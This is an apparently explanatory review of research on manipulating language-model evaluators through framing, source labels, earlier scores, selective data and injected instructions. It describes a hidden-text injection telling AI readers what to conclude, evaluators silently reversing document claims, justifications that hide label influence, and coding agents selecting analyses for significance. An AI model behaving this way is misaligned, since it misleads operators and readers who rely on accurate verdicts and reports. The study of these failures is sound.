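# Whether language-model evaluators can be manipulated through framing, selective inputs or injected content

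## What a language-model evaluator does, and the claim that it cannot misrepresent data

A language-model evaluator is a language model that reads material it is given and returns a judgement, such as a score, a label, a written review or an interpretation of a table. Conferences use them to review papers, some judges consult them about the meaning of words, and AI researchers use them to grade the output of other models. Part of their appeal is speed, and part is the idea that a machine with nothing to gain will report data without distorting it.

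Someone can change the evaluator's judgement without changing the facts by rewording the text around the data (framing), submitting only some of the data (selection), or planting an instruction inside the data (injection).

### What goes in and what comes out

The operator sets up an evaluator and writes its instructions. The supplier provides the material to be evaluated, such as an author submitting a paper or a company bidding for a contract. There may also be a requester, who asks for a particular reading of the data. One person can hold all three roles, as when a researcher pastes a results table into a chatbot and asks for help showing that the treatment worked.

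The text that reaches the model includes the operator's task instructions, the supplied material, and whatever surrounds them, such as a cover letter, a file name, earlier turns of the conversation, or a remark that the team hopes to publish soon. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), called the context, and the model computes its answer from that sequence. Chat systems insert markers to show where instructions stop and a document begins, but the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, so the model can still follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction.

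*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluator as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of items to judge, C is the evaluation context (instructions, criteria, worked examples, earlier conversation) and R is the result. The evaluator gives an absolute assessment of one item, a preference between two, or a ranking of more, and may include written reasons with any of these. Software then often extracts a number from the answer or averages several runs, so the verdict, the output that someone finally acts on, can be much shorter than what the model wrote.

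### Three current uses

The largest deployment in scientific reviewing so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar per paper.

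The system first converted each PDF into plain marked-up text and passed both versions on. Five stages then examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Two of these stages had a code interpreter for checking calculations, and one had web search. A further stage drafted the review, another criticised the draft, and a final stage revised it. Each review stage received the prompts and results of all the earlier ones, so an early misreading stayed in the context of later stages unless one of them caught it.

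These reviews included no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, but the senior committee members who decided which papers went forward could read them. In a survey, 13.8% of the committee members and reviewers who answered a question about it said that the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper. In written comments, respondents praised the system's impartiality as a safeguard against human variability but complained that it misread some equations and tables.

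Judges also use language models, in a less organised way but arguably with more at stake per case. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance contract. In *Ross v. United States*, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, while a dissenting judge used its outputs to support the dissent.

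The third use is grading within research. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 manuscripts for which well-paid experts had already written 134 reviews. They relied mainly on another model, GPT-5.5, to decide which review of each paper was better, and three former journal editors judged a sample.

### The claim, and who makes it

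The strongest argument that a language-model evaluator cannot misrepresent data is that it lacks the motives that lead people to do so, such as advancing a career, renewing a grant, defending a theory or discrediting a rival. On this view, the evaluator applies the same instructions to every document, and any errors it makes will be random because nothing biases them in one direction. Anyone who doubts a verdict can also run the evaluator again.

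No identifiable source holds this position in full, but parts of it are widely repeated. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as the cabinet minister responsible for public procurement. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as promising that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible". The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025) described the new minister as impervious to bribes and threats because it is a bot. In research, Allen and Peterson (2026) come closest in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, where they write that "LLMs face no career incentives to find surprising results". They offer this as one possibility and contrast it with another, that systems tuned to satisfy users may learn to produce the conclusions users seem to expect.

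The premise does not reliably support the conclusion. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* argues that "LLMs have no stake in whether a finding is true" and treats this as a reason to keep them out of reviewing. On that view, a reviewer that cannot be embarrassed by a mistake lacks one of the reasons human reviewers have to be careful.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "misrepresent" means. If it means deceiving on purpose, a system without purposes cannot do it, so the claim is true by definition but of little use to anyone holding a wrong verdict. If it means giving a false account of the data, motive is irrelevant, and this is the meaning that matters to a person who has to act on a verdict. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses the second meaning, counting as misinformation any content that contradicts the best available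 evidence, whatever produced it. Her opening example is Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers, though nobody at Google wanted it to.

Having no stake in a result also doesn't guarantee an unslanted analysis. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 research teams analysed the same dataset to answer the same question, with career incentives largely removed. The teams' estimated odds ratios still ranged from 0.89, a slightly negative effect, to 2.93, a nearly threefold increase in the odds. Differences in how the teams set up the problem explained the spread, while prior beliefs and expertise did not. The experiment had no known right answer, so some of the spread may be legitimate disagreement, but it suggests that conclusions can still vary considerably without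 a motive to favour one.

When a model does the reading, the supplier still has a stake in the result, and the requester may have one too. So does the company that built the model, which is the main worry of Curl and colleagues. They cite the discovery that xAI's Grok 3 had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's head of engineering blamed an unnamed employee and said that xAI had reversed the change. Diella may well be impossible to bribe, but a bidder can still try to influence the minister's decision through what it writes in the bid.

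### Four claims and a formula

"It only reports what the data say" bundles together several claims that can come out differently, and each needs its own test.

1. The evaluator reports the supplied figures correctly.
2. Its verdict depends only on the evidence, and not on how someone words, labels or orders that evidence.
3. Its verdict holds for all the relevant evidence, and not just for the part that the supplier chose to submit.
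4. It follows the operator's instructions and not the supplier's.

A small piece of notation keeps them apart. Write the verdict as

V = f(T, D, P)

where T is the task the operator set, D is the evidence, P is the presentation (wording, labels, order, surrounding remarks) and f is whatever the model does with them. Claim 1 is then about content: any figure that V attributes to the material must appear in D. Claim 2 says that f(T, D, P) = f(T, D, P′) for any two presentations P and P′ of the same evidence. Claim 3 says that if a supplier submits only S, a part of D, then f(T, S, P) = f(T, D, P). Claim 4 says that T comes from the operator alone and that no text in the supplied material gets to act as part of it.

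Claim 2 is close to what Allen and Peterson call integrity, the property that "conclusions are determined by evidence alone". They distinguish it from statistical robustness. A robustness check varies choices that an analyst could defend, such as which patients to include, and those choices may legitimately change the estimate. A test of integrity varies only things that are irrelevant to the answer, so a conclusion can pass every robustness check and still change when someone describes the same problem differently.

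The model receives T, D and P as a single string, and the operator makes the division between them. Separating D from P also takes some care. If a table labels an outcome as the main target the researchers named in advance, that label is evidence, and a good evaluator should respond to it. Calling the same outcome "exciting" adds nothing to D. A test of claim 2 therefore depends on its author correctly judging that the changed words carry no information.

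### One trial, manipulated three ways

In an invented trial of a sleep supplement, researchers measured 20 outcomes. Only one, the time people took to fall asleep, showed a significant difference at the 5% level, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur no more than one time in twenty if the supplement did nothing. If the supplement affected none of the 20 outcomes, chance alone would still produce about one significant result, so the trial is weak evidence of any effect. The operator asks the evaluator whether the trial shows that the supplement improves sleep, and a fair answer is no.

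Framing keeps all 20 rows but changes their presentation. In one version, the heading is "Effects on 20 sleep outcomes" and the rows are in alphabetical order. In the other, the heading is "A faster way to fall asleep", the significant row comes first, and a covering note mentions how much the team has invested in the product. D is identical in both versions, so if the answer changes from no to yes, the change in P caused it and claim 2 fails.

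With selection, the supplier submits a one-row table in which every number is true. The evaluator may copy the figure perfectly, ignore all adjectives, follow its operator's instructions exactly and answer yes, which is reasonable given that table. Claims 1, 2 and 4 still hold, but claim 3 fails because S has replaced D, and the evaluator had no part in choosing S.

Injection can work even when the supplier submits the complete table without a flattering headline. The supplier adds a line in white type on a white page, invisible to a person looking at it, that tells any AI system reading the document to conclude that the supplement works. If the model treats the line as part of its task, the supplier has in effect written part of T.

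The same wrong answer can come from three different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, an operator who removes every headline and adjective does not restore the 19 rows missing from the table.

### Telling a manipulated verdict from a noisy one

A single verdict cannot reveal manipulation, because it doesn't show how the evaluator would have judged the unmanipulated version. Researchers therefore run paired tests, in which the evaluator judges two versions of an item that differ in one feature, and compare the verdicts. Order is a common feature to check, since evaluators that choose between two candidates sometimes favour one position regardless of content. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that in the King and Worthington study, GPT-5.5 judged every pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won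 only if the model preferred it both times.

Two measures summarise such tests. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the manipulated feature changes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the verdict the manipulator wanted. The two rates can differ widely because a verdict may flip towards or away from the one the manipulator wanted.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents built from identical templates. One document in each pair asserted something the model believes, and the other asserted the opposite. (The pairs differ in what the document claims, so this is a test of claim 1, but the counting works the same way.) The model with the smallest effect was faithful only to the document it agreed with in 70 pairs, and only to the one it disagreed with in 35. The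 outcome therefore changed in 105 pairs, or 11%, while the net movement was under 4%. The appropriate statistical test is McNemar's, which ignores the pairs that did not change and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would allow, as they did here.

An attack success rate should also be compared with a baseline. If an evaluator would have recommended 30% of a set of papers without the attack, a 35% success rate means the attack had very little effect.

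A language model's answers are also noisy. It usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same input can yield different answers on different runs. Human reviewers are noisy too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Anyone who had changed the font between the two committees and counted the reversals would have wrongly concluded that the font had a large effect.

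The remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. Suppose an operator reruns the evaluator on 200 reports without changing any of the input, and 10 verdicts (5%) change. A run with new wording changes 44 (22%). The difference, 17 percentage points, is the effect to attribute to the wording. Reporting 22% would overstate that effect by almost a third.

Subtraction is only an approximation, because with a yes-or-no verdict, noise will sometimes reverse a flip that the wording caused and hide the effect. If noise and wording act independently and the noise is the same under both wordings, the observed rate is 0.05 + 0.90w, where w is the true share of verdicts that the wording moves. An observed rate of 22% then implies a w of about 19%. The correction is small here, but it grows as the evaluator gets noisier. Zahraei and colleagues instead make each model always take its most probable next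 token. This removes most of the randomness, but it also means they test a steadier system than many people will use.

### Errors when nobody manipulates anything

Claim 1 can fail even without manipulation. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (September 2026) measured errors in a question-and-answer game in which the answering model makes one binary judgement per round. Five leading models answered wrongly in between 0 and 3.5% of the rounds judged. A sixth, Claude Opus 5, did so in between 3.3% and 20.8%, so a recent model from a leading laboratory is not necessarily an accurate reader.

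Low error rates like 3.5% apply to single judgements, but an evaluator usually has to make many. If a model errs independently on 3.5% of judgements, the chance that it gets at least one of the sleep trial's 20 outcomes wrong is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance is still close to 10%.

Language models tend to be less reliable with longer material. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that a set of mostly 2025 open-weight models correctly extracted between 86.3% and 96.7% of the facts they were asked to find in a collection of about 128,000 tokens. Models also make up answers to questions about things the documents never mention. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that only 7 of 35 models did this less than 10% of the time with 32,000 tokens of text, and no model stayed below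 10% with 200,000 tokens. Newer models may well do better.

The two best comparisons of human and AI reviewers differ on which are more accurate. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers raised more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, although their correct points were more often significant and well supported. King and Worthington found that Claude Opus 4.8's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. The studies do not strictly contradict each other, because King and Worthington tested a newer model and relied mainly on another AI system to judge the reviews, whereas Kim and colleagues used specialists. It seems likely that AI reviewers became more accurate between the two studies,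 but it is hard to say by how much.

Evaluators also miss errors. For a benchmark, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers and ran the AAAI-26 system on the altered versions. Its reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single plain prompt. Someone submitting one of these papers would therefore have had a better than one-in-three chance that a given planted error would go unmentioned, without doing anything to hide it.

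Language models can make more errors on documents that contradict what they have learned. This is the most damaging finding for the strong form of the claim, which says that a model without a stake errs only at random. In the paired documents of Zahraei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of documents whose central claim agreed with what it had learned, but 66.7% of those whose claim did not. The documents shared a template, and the task was only to report what each one said. The 66.7% figure counts refusals as failures, and refusal was Claude's usual way of failing on the safety-related documents. Tulu-3 70B, an open-weight model, behaved worse after the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In 46.9% of cases on the safety-related set, it reported the opposite of what the document claimed without indicating that it had done so.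 A refusal is visible in the output, but a reader can detect a silent reversal only by checking the original document, which the evaluator was meant to make unnecessary.

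## How question wording, source labels and earlier scores change a verdict

An evaluator that copies every figure correctly can still fail claim 2, which requires the verdict to stay the same when only the presentation changes. The most direct tests keep the judged text the same and change something around it, such as the wording of the question, a line naming the author, a score from an earlier round, or a sentence about the verdict's consequences. The operator writes the question, the supplier often fills in the author line, and software may carry an earlier score forward without anyone deciding that it should.

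### Asking whether something is so, or is not so

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 evaluators opposite questions about the same items, such as "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?" In three tasks of 1,000 items each, the evaluators judged whether an answer was truthful, whether a text was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. In the fourth, jailbreak detection, they judged whether a chatbot's response gave usable help with a prohibited goal, using 300 items. An evaluator contradicted itself if it answered yes to both questions about an item, or no to both. The table shows how often eight of the 14 did so, in per cent.

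| Evaluator | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 |
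| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

No evaluator was fully consistent, though the large ones were far more consistent than the small ones. Noise explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers ran GPT-5-mini three times on unchanged prompts, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items, so wording accounts for about five percentage points of its inconsistency. An evaluator that is consistent on one task may also be inconsistent on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar items and 70.9% of the toxicity items.

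Some contradictions come from a general lean towards one answer, whatever the content. Let *a* be the share of items where the evaluator answers yes to both versions of a question, and *b* the share where it answers no to both. Inconsistency is then *a* + *b*. Every consistent pair contains one yes and one no, so the overall share of yes answers is 50% + (*a* − *b*)/2, where (*a* − *b*)/2 is the lean. An evaluator can have almost no lean and still contradict itself often. Llama 3.2 1B had a lean of only 0.2 points because its double yeses and double noes nearly cancelled out. Qwen 2.5 3B leaned 18 points towards no and often rejected both versions of a question. The larger Llama models leaned slightly towards yes and the OpenAI models slightly towards no. For GPT-5, the figures imply that roughly four in five contradictions were double noes.

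An operator who asks only one version of the question can't tell whether the answer comes from the content or from the evaluator's tendency to say yes or no. Suppose an evaluator that tends to answer no reads the sleep-supplement trial. Asked whether the trial shows that the supplement works, it correctly answers no, but it might have said the same about a good trial. Asked whether the trial fails to show that the supplement works, it may wrongly answer no again. Only opposite answers to the two questions suggest that the content decided the verdict.

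Hwang and colleagues also asked for a one-sentence reason for each answer. One item was a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing its specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, saying the description was only generic. It answered no to both questions about a plan to steal from a charity, saying first that the response was too vague and then that it described a specific tactic. Each reason would look sensible to someone who saw only that answer.

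The models may just have trouble with negation, rather than being steered by wording more broadly. The experiment didn't test any other kind of rewording, such as euphemism. Either way, operators have the same practical problem, because two questions with the same meaning produce incompatible verdicts on the same text.

### Who supposedly wrote it

Source labels have larger and stranger effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no source given and once under each of nine source labels: "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, and each of the four models by name. This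 produced 192,000 ratings.

When no source was named, the models' agreement with one another's statements averaged above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model, by 6.2 points over the whole dataset and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

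Individual cases show how such averages arise. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labelled American, with the explanation that the statement did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models infer what a person from a given country ought to think and then rate the statement by how well it matches. This fits the results better than simple hostility to China does, since the China label had no visible effect on environmental topics and slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement on the war in Gaza.

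Labels that only distinguished people from machines changed average agreement by less than one point in that experiment. They had a more consistent effect in *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured trust. The study used 150 health questions, each answered by a human professional and by GPT-4o, and labelled the answers "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of who had written them. Forty people without medical training rated their trust at an average of 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight language models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were significant.

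Sun and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. In the open-weight models they examined, each token of the label received more attention (the weight a model gives to a piece of text when computing its answer) than each token of the health advice, and the gap was wider for the human label. But a meaningless placebo label, "TAG", drew the most attention, so attention alone can't explain the extra trust. The models' ratings were less certain under the AI label than under either of the other labels, which suggests that the meaning of the words "AI-Generated" partly explains the difference in trust.

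The effects look bigger when the evaluator has to pick a winner. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labelled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% of the time after the swap. These are net changes, so the share of individual verdicts that flipped may be higher. Several of the smaller shifts, of three to five points on 100 pairs, could easily be noise. Forced choices probably magnify the effect of a label because a very slight preference is enough to decide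 between two nearly equal texts.

One experiment found that source labels had little effect on language-model evaluators. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Comments were labelled as written by a human, an AI, or one assisted by the other, or had no label. The labels strongly affected people, who rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the author was supposedly human and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. The models differed considerably in strictness, and Gemini was best at separating sound comments from unsound ones.

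Both this experiment and the health one tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference in results can't be explained only by some models being more susceptible to labels. The task also seems to matter, because a fallacy is visible in the comment itself, while trust in medical advice depends partly on who gives it.

### A score from an earlier round

Many automated systems send a rejected text back for revision and evaluate it again, often with the old score in the context. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one, which psychologists call anchoring. In the classic experiment, people who watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

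Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score influences evaluators. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the evaluator saw only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, it also saw short metadata that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn this score at random from below the pass mark, but the evaluator had no way of knowing it was random.

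Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores changed most, falling by 0.71 points on average for the same texts, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores changed by only 0.03, and Llama 3.1 8B's change of 0.01 was indistinguishable from zero, but scores from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell by 0.25. Neither size nor general ability predicts how much a model's scores shift. The estimate for Claude is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14, because the experiment used only 20 texts. Scores for code reviews hardly changed, while those for other kinds of text fell by about 0.3 on average.

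It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the usual sense. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The model may be reacting partly to the number and partly to the information that the text has already failed once. The experiment cannot separate these effects because the attempt number and the score always appeared together. It also included no earlier scores above the pass mark, so it does not show whether a supplier could raise a score by quoting a glowing earlier review.

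A second experiment used 441 real marketing messages that people had classified for compliance with a company's rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when given only the message, but 11.3% when the metadata included the older model's wrong label. For the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of the 167 verdicts that had been right without the metadata changed to the planted label.

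Telling the evaluator to ignore the metadata had mixed results. For the summary, the warning barely changed the drop in score (0.46 points against 0.43), while asking the evaluator to reason through each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63. For the marketing messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, although 7 of 163 correct verdicts still changed to the planted label. An operator would have to test a warning on the actual task before relying on it, and leaving out the old score is simpler where the workflow allows it.

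### What will happen to the one being judged

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight evaluators label the same 1,520 chatbot responses, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, as safe or unsafe in each of four conditions. The operator's instructions either did not mention consequences or included one of three statements: that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

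The largest effect the researchers highlight was on subtly harmful responses. DeepSeek-R1 (a 32-billion-parameter version) labelled 33.1% of them unsafe with no mention of consequences, and 23.3% when told that a high score would lead to wide release. The drop is surprising because the wide release of a dangerous model calls for more caution. The researchers suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a trained habit of avoiding conflict.

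The average effect is much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report a shift of about three percentage points towards leniency across two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results average only about 1.6. Unsafe labels fell by an average of 2.7 points on HarmBench but only 0.5 on WildGuard. Of the 72 combinations of evaluator, response type, consequence and benchmark, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not move. DeepSeek-R1 ran with some randomness, and there were no repeat runs to measure the variation, so its 9.8-point drop may be partly due to chance. Still, the two evaluators that ran without deliberate randomness also became more lenient on HarmBench's subtly harmful responses under every condition, by 4.0 to 7.3 points. This suggests that stated consequences can shift borderline verdicts but usually leave others unchanged. The experiment had no control with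 an equally emphatic but irrelevant sentence, so the word "IMPORTANT" at the start of each statement may account for some of the shift.

A statement about consequences doesn't ask for any particular verdict, which distinguishes it from open pressure towards a desired finding.

### Whether the stated reasons reveal the influence

Operators often ask an evaluator for an explanation, hoping the reasons will reveal a bad verdict. This sometimes works. DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation listed the supposed author's nationality as the reason it had marked down the Taiwan statement, so anyone reading it could have objected.

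By contrast, Marioriyad and colleagues found that no justification mentioned the author or date label in any condition, even where swapping the labels had moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points. The justifications cited clarity, fluency and completeness. DeepSeek may have mentioned nationality because it treated it as relevant to its answer, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini were asked about the quality of the responses.

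Gupta and colleagues report the same omission in longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these chains found no reference to the stated consequences. The search may have been faulty, because its keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A keyword search can also miss a paraphrase.

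Even with that doubt, a sensible explanation doesn't prove that a label had no effect. Comparing verdicts with and without the label is a more reliable test because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

### When a source label is evidence

A serious objection to calling all of this bias is that source labels and earlier scores can be evidence of quality. People rightly give more weight to a cardiologist's advice about chest pain than to a stranger's, and an evaluator that ignored the difference would discard useful information. The researchers in these experiments knew that the labels were arbitrary, but the models did not have that information. Without it, a low score from an earlier reviewer is a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the text.

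Labels can carry information, as the objection says, but a label is evidence only if it changes the probability of an answer to the operator's question for someone who has already read the text properly. A reader can tell from a comment alone whether it commits a fallacy, so the author's identity adds nothing. But a reader without medical knowledge may not be able to tell from the text whether a recommended dose is safe, and then it is reasonable to consider the author's qualifications.

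To be useful evidence, the label also has to be harder to attach to bad work than to good. Suppose half of all health answers are correct, and an "expert" label appears on 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Seeing the label then raises the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 67%. If suppliers can add the label themselves and all of them do, seeing it leaves the probability at 50%, and an evaluator that still trusts the label rewards them just for adding it.

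By these standards, some of the measured effects are more defensible than others. An explanation of a scientific question from 1950 may well be out of date, so GPT-4o's preference for the one dated 2025 is partly defensible, although it could also have checked the content. That reason doesn't apply to the short stories, where the date still moved its choices by 16 points. Trusting health advice more because a human wrote it is reasonable in principle, but "Human Authored" doesn't mean a doctor wrote it. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, when each kind of answer appeared equally often under both labels, both the people and the models gave higher ratings to the answers GPT-4o had written, so the label's effect ran against their own assessment of the text.

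The nationality effect is the hardest to defend. The models had to rate their own agreement with a statement, and a claim about Taiwan's sovereignty does not become less sound because a Chinese person makes it. DeepSeek's explanation instead concerned whether the statement was typical of its supposed author. If anything, someone who disagrees with their own government is less likely to be merely repeating its position.

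The operator's purpose may rule out using a label even if it predicts quality. Papers from famous laboratories might be better on average, but a reviewer's job is to assess the paper at hand, so journals often hide authors' names. Similarly, a public tender is supposed to compare bids without regard to the bidder's nationality.

Showing an evaluator an earlier score can improve its verdict but stop that verdict from serving as an independent check. Suppose two reviewers each reach the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time and make their errors independently. When they agree, they are right 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) of the time, or about 94%. If the second reviewer copies the first, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. An operator who wants the best single estimate can reasonably show the evaluator a genuine earlier score, but should leave it out of the context when the goal is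 a second opinion.

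## How a requester's preferred result changes the reading of data

Requesters often make clear which verdict they want, for example by saying that they hope a treatment worked, believe a policy is harmful, or need a finding they can publish. Language models tend to give the answer the requester seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is easy to spot when a model agrees with a false statement, but harder to spot in a data analysis, because the requester's preference can change the result at several stages.

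In the sleep-supplement trial, for example, an analyst first chooses a method, including which of the 20 outcomes to test and which participants' data to use. Software then computes estimates. A decision rule turns the estimates into a verdict, perhaps by counting the supplement as effective if people fell asleep faster and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the supplement did nothing) is below 0.05. Finally, someone writes the conclusion. A preference for one result can change the method or the decision rule even when every estimate is calculated correctly, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

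### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) data from a simulated trial of an employment programme. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at both 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of the outcomes. The instructions asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study and let the agents choose the outcome, participants and adjustments. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 54% of the time.

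Testing many outcomes would produce some of these significant results by chance. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, an analyst who tested them all and reported the smallest p-value would find a significant result in 60% of datasets with no real effects (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Claude's rate is close to that. GPT-6-Luna's rate of 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so it was presumably also searching through subgroups or different adjustments.

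On new datasets with no effects, the programs that GPT-6-Luna wrote found significant effects 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid 5% test should. The false findings therefore came from choosing an analysis because of its result, not from errors in computing the estimates.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured this by resetting the agent and running it again on random subsamples of the data. Where its original analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the reported one, the agent chose that analysis again 10.1% of the time. On the other subsamples it did so only 0.31% of the time. They summarise the dependence in a selection multiplier,

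λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis | its p-value is at most u) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis),

where u is the p-value the agent reported. Multiplying u by λ gives a p-value that allows for the selection. The median multiplier was 19, and with that multiplier a reported p-value of 0.01 is worth only 0.19.

The instructions did not tell the agents to cheat, and even encouraged them to discuss the finding's exploratory nature. A requester who only wanted a lead for the next study may have received something useful, but the p-value misleads anyone who doesn't know how the agent found it. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently kept to the same analysis, while GPT-6.1-Sol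 was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable.

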